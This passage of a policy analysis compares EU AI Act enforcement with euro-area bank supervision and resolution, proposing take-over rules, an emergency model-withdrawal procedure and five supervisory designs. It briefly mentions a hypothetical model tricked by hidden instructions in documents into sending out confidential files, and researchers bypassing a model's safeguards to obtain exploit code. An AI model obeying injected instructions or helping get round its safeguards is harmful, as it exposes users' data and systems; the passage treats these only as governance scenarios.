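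Neither case shows that a rarely used power is useless, because the threat of losing a case may be enough to make a national authority pursue it. Suppose pursuing a case costs an authority €20,000 in staff time, and the embarrassment of losing it to the centre would be as bad as losing €80,000. The authority will pursue the case if it thinks the chance of a take-over is above 25%. Take-overs would be rare if this threat worked, but they would also be rare if the centre noticed nothing, so their number is weak evidence of how well the power works. PNB Banka and Pilatus are more worrying, because in both cases someone had found serious problems long before the ECB used its strongest powers.

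### How ready the national AI authorities are

The AI Office would have to monitor far more authorities than the ECB, which deals with about twenty. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS counts roughly 2,000, an average of 74 per member state, and considers that member states met their duty to notify them. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's March 2026 list, which had contact points for only eight of 27 countries, or with the fact that Denmark had no supervisor that August.

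The counts probably measure different things. Many of the 2,000 are likely to be bodies that already check toys, lifts or medical devices and now also cover AI. A country can have dozens of these and still lack the single contact point through which other authorities reach them. Surveys also differ in which bodies they count as authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) includes bodies that governments had only announced or proposed, as well as those they had formally designated. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, a database from Ireland's ADAPT research centre, maps the main regulators country by country because responsibility is so fragmented.

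The March figure has probably risen since, but a designation is little evidence that an authority can examine a recruitment tool. If a member state designates no authority, the European Commission can open an infringement procedure, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. That procedure often takes years and can end before the Court of Justice. Because it is directed at the state, it would not get any particular tool examined in the meantime.

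### What Article 81 covers

The Union safeguard procedure in Article 81 is the AI Act's closest equivalent to a central check on national cases, and the July 2026 amendment did not change it. Suppose the Irish authority takes the Lithuanian tool off the Irish market and notifies the Commission and the other countries. The Lithuanian authority has three months to object. If it does, or if the Commission thinks the measure breaches EU law, the Commission consults the Irish authority and the firm and evaluates the measure.

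The Commission must decide within six months of the notification. If it finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the tool in its market. Otherwise Ireland must withdraw the measure. For practices that the Act prohibits, objections are due within 30 days and the decision within 60 days.

This procedure can stop an authority from going too far and can extend one country's good decision to the other 26. But the Commission can only review a measure that a national authority has already taken. If the Lithuanian and Irish authorities both do nothing, there is no measure to object to, and the Commission cannot use Article 81 to step in.

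The AI Office also has no power to take over a national case. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave it exclusive responsibility for certain systems but did not provide for adding others case by case. A Lithuanian authority could not hand over the recruitment tool, even if it wanted to, the way the Latvian supervisor handed over PNB Banka. It could only ask the AI Office to examine the model.

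### What a take-over rule for AI would need

When a fault can be corrected in the model alone, the AI Office already has most of the access it needs, so taking over supervision of the tool built on it would add little. Taking over would help most when the correction requires changes to both the model and the tool, or when a national authority will not act on a tool sold in many countries.

The trigger for a central takeover should be something an outsider can verify. It could be a request from the national authority, or inaction, such as the authority not opening a case within 30 days of receiving a warning with test results attached. "High supervisory standards" is a poor trigger for AI because nobody has yet established what the normal standard is. A serious fault should not be enough either, since a capable national authority may already be dealing with it.

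To justify taking over a case, the AI Office should have to reproduce the fault in the tool and record what the national authority has done about it. It would therefore need to be able to test an independent firm's tool before taking over, as the ECB did when it inspected PNB Banka. Such a test might often make the takeover unnecessary, because a national authority that receives clear results has less reason to hesitate.

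The ECB took 104 days from the Latvian request to the start of direct supervision. A tool that assesses 5,000 applicants a month would assess about 17,000 in that time. A six-week limit, with two weeks for the national authority to reply and four for the AI Office to decide, would reduce this to about 7,000. The AI Office might also need the power to suspend the tool's automatic rejections while it decides, at least when the test results are clear.

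The case should return to the national authority once the firm has corrected the fault and the tool has passed a repeat test. The ECB can return a bank to national supervision when it no longer considers direct supervision necessary, but this leaves the timing to the ECB. An AI rule could return the case automatically after a year unless the AI Office gave reasons for keeping it. Without such a rule, the Office might accumulate old cases, and the national authority would not learn from them.

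National equality bodies would also need access to the AI Office's files while it had the case. Under the amended Article 77, they get documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority, so the duty to provide those documents should pass to the AI Office along with the case.

None of this would work for a country with no functioning authority, which needs money and staff. A take-over rule can deal with an occasional failure, but if 1,000 high-risk systems were spread evenly over 20 countries and four of them had no supervisor, 200 systems could meet an inaction trigger at once. That is more than five for each of the 36 evaluators Stan counted in July 2026.

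### Which court reviews a joint decision

A bank normally challenges an NCA's decision in a national court, while it challenges an ECB decision in the General Court in Luxembourg. The right court is less obvious when the NCA prepares a decision and the ECB adopts it.

The Court of Justice settled this in *Berlusconi and Fininvest* (case C-219/17) in December 2018. Former Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi held a large stake in Banca Mediolanum through his company Fininvest. The Bank of Italy proposed that the ECB oppose the holding, and the ECB did so in October 2016. Berlusconi and Fininvest challenged the ECB's decision before the EU courts in Luxembourg and the Bank of Italy's proposal before an Italian court.

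The Court ruled that the Italian court could not review the Bank of Italy's proposal. The ECB made the final decision and could reject the proposal, so only the EU courts could review the procedure, including any error at the national stage that affected the outcome. When a national act binds the EU institution, national courts review that act, because otherwise no court would examine the decision that determined the outcome.

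This prevents two courts from giving conflicting answers about one decision, but it is slow. The Court of Justice annulled the ECB's decision in September 2024, nearly eight years after the ECB adopted it.

By the same logic, if a Lithuanian official helped the AI Office investigate a developer's own recruitment tool, the developer would challenge the final decision before the EU courts in Luxembourg. Its lawyers might find it hard to tell whether the AI Office or the national authority made a mistake, because the European Parliament and Council excluded correspondence between the two from the company's right to see the file. The Office can still disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach. If national officials carry out an inspection under national law, the developer might be able to challenge it separately in that country's courts.

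*Berlusconi* does not help with an inherited fault in an independent tool, because the two levels take separate decisions. The Lithuanian firm might persuade a Lithuanian court that the model caused the low scores and that the order to repair the tool was unfair. The developer might persuade the General Court that its model met every duty in the Act. Both judgments could be legally correct, and nobody would then have to fix the fault. The Lithuanian court could ask the Court of Justice what the Act means, but that would not settle what caused the scores.

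A take-over would bring the tool and the model before the same court, but it would force a ten-person firm to litigate against the Commission in Luxembourg. PNB Banka's experience there was not encouraging. After the bank became insolvent, its lawyer complained that the Latvian insolvency administrator was denying him documents and money. The General Court replied that the bank had not shown it had taken the administrator to court in Latvia. The court rejected the bank's challenge to the inspection and, in a parallel judgment, *PNB Banka AS v European Central Bank* (2022), its challenge to the take-over.

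The bank argued on appeal that such decisions had "structural immunity" from review. In *Case C‑100/23 P* (2025), more than six years after the take-over, the Court of Justice dismissed the take-over appeal without deciding whether that was true, because the bank had not engaged with the General Court's main reasoning.

Companies can also seek relief from lawmakers. *The Banking Union and Union Courts* notes that lawmakers exempted L-Bank from ECB supervision after the bank lost in court.

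### What auditors may see

Courts review single decisions when someone sues. Auditors can ask whether supervision works in general, provided they can see the files.

The European Court of Auditors has less power over the ECB than over other EU institutions. To protect the central bank's independence, the ECB's statute limits the Court to examining the "operational efficiency of the management of the ECB". During the 2016 audit, the ECB relied on this limit to withhold documents that the auditors thought were necessary to judge whether its supervision was efficient. In 2019 the two institutions signed a memorandum of understanding on access, which made cooperation easier but did not change the statute.

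Some national auditors also say they cannot see everything about less significant banks, because the ECB may regard certain documents as its own. How much access they have lost varies by country, since some audit offices could never examine the quality of banking supervision. The Dutch audit office could, and it examined how the Dutch central bank supervised small and medium-sized banks. It recommended that the central bank explain to these banks why they faced higher requirements than significant banks. Latvia's audit office had the power to audit the supervisor of PNB Banka but had not used it before the SSM began.

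The AI Office should be easier to audit. It is part of the Commission, which the European Court of Auditors has full powers to audit, and a new EU agency would normally be in the same position. Auditors could still face the same problem as at national level if national authorities and the AI Office exchanged files without agreeing who may show them to an auditor. A sentence in the law allowing auditors at either level to see shared files, under the usual confidentiality rules, would prevent most of this problem.

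### Whether the AI Office should leave the Commission

The EU treaties forbid the ECB from taking instructions from governments or other EU institutions. The chair of its Supervisory Board answers questions in the European Parliament, but Parliament cannot tell the ECB how to treat a bank. The AI Office's decisions are legally the Commission's. Commissioners must not take instructions from governments either, but the Commission also proposes laws, promotes European industry and negotiates with other countries. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and without bias.

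The Commission's roles as enforcer and negotiator can conflict. Uuk reports that in autumn 2026, while the Commission was investigating two American developers, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. An American government that disliked the investigations could offer concessions in the talks if the Commission dropped them. There is no sign that this has happened, and Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. However, an enforcement agency with no part in the negotiations could not make such a trade.

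A separate agency could also have its own budget, with fees from developers, and would not have to compete with the rest of the Commission for posts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, and that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement. National authorities could sit on the agency's board, as NCAs do on the ECB's Supervisory Board. That might make them more willing to share evidence, but it could also bring back the home bias.

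However, the Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act against large platforms, so a separate agency would have to coordinate with it on every AI system built into those platforms. EU case law also limits how much discretion lawmakers can give an agency. A 2014 ruling on the EU's securities regulator allows agencies to take binding decisions under well-defined conditions. Deciding whether an advanced model's systemic risks are acceptable requires broader judgement, and a developer would surely challenge the agency's power to do so in court.

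The strongest argument against starting now is probably how long it would take. The Commission proposed the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which will begin direct supervision in January 2028, in July 2021, six and a half years earlier. At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in January 2027 would start direct supervision in mid-2033, more than five years after the high-risk rules begin to apply to recruitment tools. Experienced staff might also leave during the move, and the AI Office has few to spare.

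Lawmakers could make the AI Office more independent without moving it by giving its head a fixed term, protecting its enforcement budget and requiring more openness about cases it declines to pursue. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, with the company's name. But if it refuses a national authority's request to act, it has to explain the refusal only to that country's contact point. Political pressure would be hardest to detect in those refusals, so publishing them, without trade secrets, would be an easy first step.

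## Withdrawing a model or closing a bank when powers are split

The six-week limit suggested for take-overs would be far too long if attackers could steal patient records through any product built on a shared model. Someone would have to decide within hours whether to switch the model off, and the other authorities would have to know what to do next. Euro-area authorities have closed banks that quickly, with the powers split between two EU bodies and the national authorities.

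### How the euro area closes a failing bank

The ECB declares a bank "failing or likely to fail", for example because it will soon be unable to pay its depositors. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), a separate EU agency, then checks whether a private rescue or a supervisory measure could prevent the failure. If neither could, the SRB decides whether the public interest requires "resolution", in which authorities keep the bank's essential services running while shareholders and some creditors bear the losses. If it does not, the bank goes through insolvency proceedings under national law. The SRB can also make the declaration itself if it tells the ECB that it intends to and the ECB does not act within three days.

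The procedure worked quickly for Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank that was running out of cash. The ECB declared it failing on 6 June 2017. Overnight, the SRB wiped out the shareholders and junior bondholders and sold the bank to Santander for €1, and the branches opened as usual in the morning. The SRB had started looking for a buyer before the declaration, and its decision left no major question for a national court or government. If coordination failed, it did so before the declaration. Former shareholders argued that leaks about a possible wind-up had accelerated the withdrawals, but the EU's General Court dismissed the main challenges to the sale in 2022.

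On 23 June, less than three weeks later, the ECB declared that two banks in the Italian region of Veneto, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, were failing. This time the SRB decided that resolution was not in the public interest because the banks' failure was unlikely to harm financial stability significantly. Two days later the Italian government put them into liquidation and sold their healthy parts to a larger bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. The government supported the sale with about €4.8 billion in cash and up to €12 billion in guarantees. The European Commission approved this aid because it judged that liquidation without support would seriously disturb the regional economy.

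Both judgments could be right, since one concerned financial stability and the other the economy of Veneto. But together they let Italy spend public money, which the resolution rules would have made much harder. Coordination failed when the SRB handed the banks over to Italy, because each applied a different test of how much the banks' failure mattered.

### ABLV and the Luxembourg court

ABLV was a Latvian bank with a subsidiary in Luxembourg, and the ECB supervised both. On 13 February 2018 the US Treasury accused the parent of organising money laundering and announced a plan to cut the group off from the dollar system. The Single Resolution Board (2018) recorded that customers withdrew money from the subsidiary over the following days. On 18 February the ECB told the Latvian supervisor to freeze the parent's payments, and the supervisor did so the next day. The ECB also asked Luxembourg's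 supervisor, the CSSF, to freeze the subsidiary's payments, but the CSSF had to apply to a court.

On 23 February the ECB declared both banks failing or likely to fail, and the SRB decided not to resolve either. It announced that they would be wound up under Latvian and Luxembourg law. The parent's shareholders voted for liquidation three days later. On 27 February the CSSF asked the Luxembourg court to liquidate the subsidiary, arguing that it had to carry out the SRB's decision.

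The court refused on 9 March. Its judgment, *Jugement commercial n°2018TALCH06/00285* (Tribunal d'arrondissement de Luxembourg, 2018), notes that both sides agreed the ECB's and SRB's findings did not bind the court. Luxembourg law allowed liquidation if the bank could no longer meet its obligations to everyone with a claim on it. The CSSF had filed the EU bodies' findings but no documents about the bank's finances. The bank showed that it held €38.3 million and $13.5 million in cash, against pending withdrawals of €21.6 million and $5.0 million.

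The court suspended the bank's payments for six months, because Luxembourg law allows this when a bank has lost the confidence of potential lenders. The evidence for this included the SRB's own announcement that the bank would be wound up. The announcement could not prove that the bank was unable to pay, but it helped make the bank impossible to run normally.

The Tribunal d'arrondissement de Luxembourg later extended the suspension to February 2019. It ordered liquidation on 2 July 2019, more than 16 months after the SRB's announcement, according to the CSSF's *Dissolution and judicial liquidation* (2019). The legal ground was that the suspension had failed to repair the bank's situation. The court could not have used this ground in March 2018 because there had been no earlier suspension.

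In this case coordination failed between the SRB and the national court. The EU bodies had assessed whether the bank was likely to fail, but the court had to decide whether it could still pay its debts, and only the bank gave the court evidence on that. In May 2021 the Court of Justice rejected the bank's appeal against the ECB's declaration because the declaration was only a preparatory step with no binding effect (The Baltic Times, *Court of Justice of the EU rejects ABLV Bank's appeal*, 2021). In 2019 the EU amended its rules to require member states to ensure that a failing bank is wound up in an orderly way if the authorities decide not to resolve it.

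### Gaps in the ECB's crisis procedures

The European Court of Auditors' *The operational efficiency of the ECB's crisis management for banks* (2018) reports that the ECB and the SRB had not agreed in advance what data the SRB would receive in a crisis. The SRB could read some ECB systems, but it did not automatically get more information as a bank's condition worsened. The ECB shared more if it was considering early intervention or otherwise thought this appropriate. The SRB therefore made many separate requests, and the ECB had to prepare and approve the data for each one.

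The ECB's guidance set no objective criteria for deciding that a bank was in crisis, and its guidance on declaring a bank failing lacked detail. It also had no procedure for moving extra staff to a supervisory team whose bank was suddenly in trouble. The ECB chaired 34 groups of supervisors for banks that operated in several countries, but by June 2017 it had concluded written cooperation agreements for only five of these groups.

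Joint decisions were slow even without an emergency. In the first round of reviewing banks' recovery plans, these groups completed the formal joint decision in only 11 of 32 cases. An emergency procedure for AI should therefore not require waiting for 27 authorities to agree.

The auditors called their findings provisional because the ECB had refused to provide important evidence. The report shows gaps in the ECB's procedures, but not whether those gaps made any particular bank failure worse.

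### Taking a model off the market under the AI Act

Suppose a new version of a shared model follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads, and attackers use this to make products built on it send them confidential files. The model underlies 300 systems in 20 countries, including the Lithuanian recruitment tool and a program that helps Irish hospitals rank emergency calls by urgency.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that the provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply with the request risks a fine. The Commission can choose to discuss the problem with the provider first. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases.

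National authorities have a right to advance notice only when the Commission acts against a system rather than a model. If the AI Office wants to take the developer's own chatbot off the Irish market, Article 75(1d) requires it to notify the Irish authority before it decides. The article sets no minimum notice period and gives the Irish authority no veto. Article 93 contains no similar duty for models, so the AI Office would not have to notify the Irish authority before withdrawing a model on which 15 tools supervised by Ireland depended.

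Article 93 does not mention the provider's customers. An Irish hospital whose program stopped working would have to seek compensation under its contracts, which might exclude interruptions caused by a legal order. It could challenge the Commission's decision in the General Court only by showing that the decision concerned it directly and individually, a test that EU courts apply strictly. The Act also has no procedure for moving customers to another model or for deciding when the original may return.

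Withdrawing a model works only if the developer controls the copies. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone. If firms have downloaded the model, the developer can stop offering it, but national authorities would have to find the systems that still use it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government became the first to order the withdrawal of a leading model, and it gave no notice. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while a small group of organisations used Mythos 5 to defend computer systems.

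On Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm in Washington, 11:21 pm in Brussels, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access to Fable and Mythos for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

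The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, the withdrawal took little away from attackers. But this account comes from the company whose product the government had banned, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

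The documented effects on customers are mostly interrupted work. The order cut short security teams' use of Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to Fable 5.

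Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few firms could have built products that depended on it, and many could return to Opus 4.8. Withdrawing a model that firms had used for a year would probably do much more damage. Birchall (2026), in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers and that European firms see few credible alternatives to American suppliers.

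The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Bove (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

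By then Anthropic had added a filter that, by its account, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests, which the company redirected to Opus 4.8. A repaired model can still disrupt the products built on it, so customers need to retest them before relying on the model.

No European authority took part in any of these decisions. The Commission's enforcement powers over models did not start until August, and even now it could not make an American company defy an American order. European authorities therefore need to be able to handle a withdrawal they did not choose.

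### Weighing removal against leaving the model running

Let p be the probability that a reported danger is real, L the daily loss if it is real and the model keeps running, and C the daily loss if every product built on the model stops. If substitute models avoid a share s of the disruption, withdrawal is better when

pL > (1 − s)C.

Suppose L is €10 million and C is €3 million. Without substitutes, the authorities should withdraw the model only if they think the danger is more than 30% likely to be real. If substitutes would prevent 80% of the disruption, the threshold falls to 6%. Preparing substitutes therefore lets authorities act on weaker evidence, which is often all they have on the first day.

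A third option is to block only the dangerous behaviour. Suppose the danger is 20% likely to be real, and a filter would prevent 90% of the harm while interrupting 5% of normal work.

| Choice | Expected daily loss without substitutes | Expected daily loss with substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | €2 million | €2 million |
| Withdraw it | €3 million | €0.6 million |
| Add the filter | €0.35 million | €0.23 million |

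The filter is the best choice once it exists. If it took 18 days to build, leaving the model running in the meantime would cost €36 million. Withdrawing the model instead would cost €54 million without substitutes and about €11 million with them.

L should include only the extra harm that this model makes possible. If attackers can do the same thing with five other models, removing this one prevents little harm. A fault in products built on the model is different, because patients' records stay exposed for as long as the hospital's program runs on the faulty model, whatever other models attackers have.

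Averages also hide large differences between products. The hotel chain can read applications itself for three weeks, but a hospital may have no staff to replace its call-sorting program that night. Some losses are also permanent, such as the secrecy of stolen hospital records, whereas a delayed job interview can still take place later. The authorities might therefore switch off most products immediately but give the hospital a few hours to move to another model, keeping its program disconnected from the internet until then.

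Removing a model can weaken security. Experts quoted by Scientific American warned that American cybersecurity depends on foreign partners who had also lost access to the models, and one called the restriction a "very blunt instrument".

### An emergency procedure

The EU could write most of the following procedure into the AI Act without creating a new body.

| Task | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
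| Declare an emergency | AI Office | 24 hours after receiving test results that others can repeat |
| Decide whether to filter, restrict or withdraw the model | Commission | 12 hours after the declaration |
| Warn users | Developer, then the firms that built on the model | Before the switch-off if waiting is safe, otherwise immediately |
| Keep essential services running | National authorities, from a list agreed in advance | Before the switch-off, or within hours of an unannounced one |
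| Order the return to service | Commission, after the AI Office has tested the repair | Review at least every seven days |

The AI Office's evaluators should decide whether the danger is real, and the Commission should weigh it against the disruption of withdrawing the model. This resembles the split between the ECB and the SRB, and the people who found the fault would not decide alone whether hospitals can cope without the model. If the Office does not answer within 24 hours, any three national authorities should be able to take their evidence directly to the Commission, much as the SRB can act when the ECB does not.

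The Commission should send its decision to every national authority with the test results attached, so that no authority or court has to rely on a bare conclusion, as the Luxembourg court did. The decision should bind all of them. A national authority could still stop a particular tool sooner, but it should not have to prove under a different legal test that the model is dangerous. An authority could keep a withdrawn model running only for services already on the agreed list.

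That list should use one definition of an essential service for the whole EU, to prevent the disagreement seen in Veneto. The definition might cover emergency care, electricity, water and payments, but not recruitment. Each country would list its own services, since the Irish authority knows better than Brussels which hospitals use the call-sorting program. The list would also record the model behind each service and the substitute.

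The developer should send the first warning because it knows its direct customers. The Lithuanian firm would then warn the hotel chain, and the Irish authority would telephone the hospitals on its list. The warning needs to identify the model version, the time of the switch-off and the safe alternatives. It should not explain how to exploit the fault until the developer has repaired it. Authorities should also avoid announcing that they are considering a withdrawal, since attackers could rush to exploit the fault.

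Services on the list should test their substitute at least twice a year. Forrester's *Total Recall*, a commentary on the June withdrawal, also recommends this, along with an inventory of every task that depends on one named model. DORA already requires financial firms to have exit plans for technology that supports critical or important functions. An older version of the same model is usually the easiest substitute, but it may have the same fault. The AI Office should therefore run its tests on the likely substitutes before the switch-off if it can. At least one substitute should come from a supplier outside the original developer's country, because an order like the American one could cover several developers at once.

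If a foreign government orders the withdrawal, the Commission and national authorities should immediately warn users and move essential services to substitutes. The AI Office would still need to find out whether the danger was real, since the same fault might exist in models the foreign order did not cover.

When the Commission withdraws a model, it should publish the conditions for the model's return. For the hidden-instruction fault, the developer might have to show that the repaired model resists the known attacks and a set of new ones. Essential services would test the repaired model first, and other products would follow, including those that reach it through a cloud company. The withdrawal should lapse after 30 days unless the Commission renews it and gives reasons, so that an order based on weak early evidence does not become permanent by default.

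The procedure also needs people on duty at night and at weekends. With 36 evaluators, the AI Office could keep two on call at all times if each took about three weeks a year. The Office should decide in advance which other work stops during an emergency, and practise the procedure with national authorities every year. In one exercise, a foreign government's letter that gives no details could arrive late on a Friday evening.

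## Comparing five designs on the same cases

The emergency procedure keeps the AI Act's basic division, in which the AI Office supervises models and national authorities supervise most systems. Lawmakers could divide the work differently, and an arrangement that works well in a sudden withdrawal may work badly when the problem is a biased recruitment tool or a careless hospital.

### Five designs

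| Design | Who supervises the shared model | Who supervises each system | Who decides when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. National network | The authority where the developer or its representative is based | National authorities | Nobody; a board of national authorities gives advice |
| B. Current AI Act | AI Office | AI Office for model developers' own systems and very large platforms, with exceptions; national authorities for the rest | Each decides its own cases; the Commission settles some disputes between countries |
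| C. Banking split | Central supervisor | Central supervisor for significant systems; national authorities for the rest | Central supervisor, which can take over any case |
| D. Joint teams | Central supervisor | National authorities | Central supervisor, after a joint team has tested whether the model, the system or both must change |
| E. Single agency | The agency | The agency | The agency |

The national network resembles EU privacy enforcement, except that no board can overrule a national authority. The banking split follows the SSM, so the centre selects systems mainly by size. The joint-team design leaves every system with national authorities, although lawmakers could keep a model developer's own chatbot under the AI Office without changing much else.

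Nobody has tried these designs on an AI fault, so the results for each case are inferred from the powers each design provides and the record of bank supervision. They also assume that whoever supervises a model has the power to order its developer to correct an inherited fault. The AI Act does not clearly give supervisors that power when the developer has met all its duties, and moving supervision to another body would not create it.

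### An update that affects 40 recruitment tools

Suppose a developer updates its model, and recruitment tools built on it by 40 small firms in 12 countries start to reject most applicants who learned the language late. Each national authority has three or four of the affected firms in its country.

Applicants and employers would complain to different authorities, and each authority would probably see a fault in only one tool. In the national network, the authorities would have to share their findings, which the law may not allow. EDPS (2026) warns that authorities enforcing different digital laws often lack an adequate legal basis for exchanging relevant information, so a data protection authority that hears of one biased tool might be unable to tell the others.

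Under the current AI Act, the Commission would hear of serious incidents but would not have to sort them by model. In the banking split, the central supervisor would watch large systems, and none of the 40 would qualify. A joint team would find the pattern quickly if the team already existed for this model and had a register of the tools built on it. The single agency would have the best chance of finding the pattern because every complaint would be in one office, provided that applicants in 12 countries know where to write.

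Every design except the national network makes a central supervisor that can test the model responsible for it. The European Union already lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code. In the national network, the authority in the country where the developer has its European base would do the testing. That authority may have no model evaluators, and its country may have no rejected applicants.

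If repairing the model is enough, one order to the developer could correct all 40 tools, and the firms would only have to retest them. The national network might produce 40 orders to small firms before anyone approached the developer. If the developer could not repair the model soon, every tool would need a workaround under any of the designs. The single agency would then have to issue all 40 orders itself, while 12 national authorities would each issue three or four.

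Having two levels of supervision also protects applicants from a supervisor's mistakes. Suppose each supervisor has an 80% chance of ordering the right correction in time, independently of the others. In the national network, the chance that all 12 authorities succeed is 0.8¹², or about 7%, but some almost certainly will. The single agency has an 80% chance of correcting every tool and otherwise corrects none. If a central supervisor can repair the model and a national authority can separately order a workaround, each tool has a 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% chance of correction.

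The extra 16 points depend on both levels continuing to work on the case. If national authorities suspend their cases when they hear the centre is investigating, the figure falls back to 80%. The current AI Act, the banking split and the joint-team design all allow a second attempt, but in the banking split a takeover happens only after someone has noticed that the first attempt failed.

Local knowledge matters even though the cause is in the model, because an evaluator in Brussels may not recognise how a late learner writes Lithuanian. A joint team would include people who do, while the single agency would have to hire them.

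The designs also differ in which courts can correct a wrong finding. Under the current AI Act, a national court might excuse the recruitment firm while an EU court excuses the developer. In the joint-team design, the central supervisor would decide where the correction should be made, so the EU courts would review that finding, by the logic of the *Berlusconi* ruling. This should produce one answer, but a ten-person firm that disagreed would have to argue its case in Luxembourg.

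### A hospital that misuses a sound system

Suppose an Irish hospital buys a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The program works well for adults, and its manual warns against using it for children. The hospital uses it for children anyway, and some of them wait too long for an ambulance.

A parent or a nurse would probably notice the problem first and report it to the hospital's management or an Irish regulator. Finding the cause would require the manual and the hospital's records, but not access to the model. The Irish authority could then solve the problem with one order to stop using the program for children. The process would be the same in the national network, under the current AI Act and in the joint-team design. If the hospital thought the order was mistaken, it could challenge it in an Irish court.

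Under the banking split, a program used by 500 hospitals would probably count as significant and move to central supervision. If the central supervisor were also responsible for everyone who uses the program, it would have to investigate one Irish hospital's emergency calls. Lawmakers could avoid this by making it responsible only for the program's maker, much as the AI Act leaves most deployers with national authorities even when the AI Office supervises the provider.

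The single agency does worst here because it would need people who understand Irish hospitals and would still depend on the Irish authorities. The European Parliament and Council require a national authority to assist the AI Office whenever an investigation or enforcement action in its country involves access to a public body's data or AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) states more generally that EU bodies need national help to take coercive measures within a member state.

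A central supervisor that spends most of its time looking for shared faults might also mistake misuse for a shared fault. If it suspended the program everywhere, 499 other hospitals would lose a tool that worked. Comparing the Irish hospital's results with those of a few others would prevent this mistake.

The joint-team design also has a weakness here. The hospital has an incentive to claim that the model is at fault, which would shift the blame to the developer. A team that answered every such claim would have little time for real inherited faults. Before calling in the team, the Irish authority should therefore have to show that the problem appears in a second system or continues when the hospital follows the manual.

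### The sudden loss of a shared model

In the third case, a foreign government orders a developer to switch off a model late on a Friday evening. Everyone notices within minutes. No European supervisor can reverse the order, so the designs are best compared by who knows which services rely on the model and can move them to a substitute.

Suppose 60 essential services in 20 countries run on the model. With an up-to-date list, each national authority would have to deal with about three of them that night. The single agency would have to deal with all 60, in many languages, and know which hospital manager to call in each country.

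Under the national network, twenty authorities might each contact the developer and recommend different substitutes without testing them. The current AI Act gives the developer one central contact, but the AI Office has no list of systems built by independent firms. The banking split would deal with the largest systems first, although a small firm's call-sorting program may matter more than a large firm's recruitment tool. Taking over a case would not help within a single night.

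In the joint-team design, the central supervisor would speak to the developer and test substitutes, and national authorities would move the services to them. The joint team would contribute little that evening beyond the register it had built beforehand. Lawmakers could add such a register to the current AI Act without creating joint teams.

Central testing, like a shared model, can spread one mistake to many services. If the central supervisor approves a substitute with a serious fault, 60 services could move to it on the same night. The central supervisor should therefore answer for its test results, and each national authority for how it moved the services in its country. Recommending two substitutes from different developers would reduce the damage from a mistake.

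These judgements can be set side by side, though they are still analysis and not measured results.

| Design | Faulty update | Misuse at one hospital | Loss of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| National network | May look like 40 separate faults; slow to reach the model | One local decision | Local response, but no common contact with the developer |
| Current AI Act | AI Office can test the model but need not connect the cases | One local decision | One contact with the developer, but no list of services |
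| Banking split | Small firms get little central attention before a take-over | Local, unless the hospital moves to the centre with the program | Large systems come first, even if small ones matter more |
| Joint teams | One finding for all 40 tools, if a team already exists | One local decision, if the hospital cannot call in the team too easily | Central tests and local switching |
| Single agency | Easiest to spot, but no second attempt if the agency errs | Little local knowledge | Consistent advice, but 60 services for one office |

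### Whether the AI Board should overrule national authorities

In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared giving EU-level AI supervision to the Commission, a separate agency, or a mixture of the two, and considered the mixture the most robust. They also suggested that the AI Office might work better as an agency with its own legal identity, like the EU's food safety and medicines authorities, because it would be more independent of the Commission's political agenda.

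Novelli and colleagues' strongest criticism is that the AI Board cannot revise a national authority's decision or settle a dispute with binding force. The European Data Protection Board can, and it has used that power to correct Ireland's authority. Novelli and colleagues worry in particular that a government in a country with weakening democracy could read the limits on biometric surveillance loosely and use AI to stifle protest. A national authority there is unlikely to stop its own government, so someone outside the country needs the power to do so.

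A binding board would improve the national network, but it would help less in the case of the 40 recruitment tools. The authorities in that case may agree about the law but disagree about whether the model caused the rejections. Representatives of 27 countries cannot settle that factual question by voting, and the board has nothing to overrule if no authority has drafted a decision. A joint team could establish the cause and leave disputes about the law to the board.

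Novelli and colleagues also propose a coordination hub where all the bodies that deal with AI would make decisions together. A hub would make it easier to see when several authorities have the same problem, but it would need legal powers as well as regular meetings. The EDPS concedes that its planned forum for digital regulators, the Digital Clearinghouse 2.0, will not be enough by itself.

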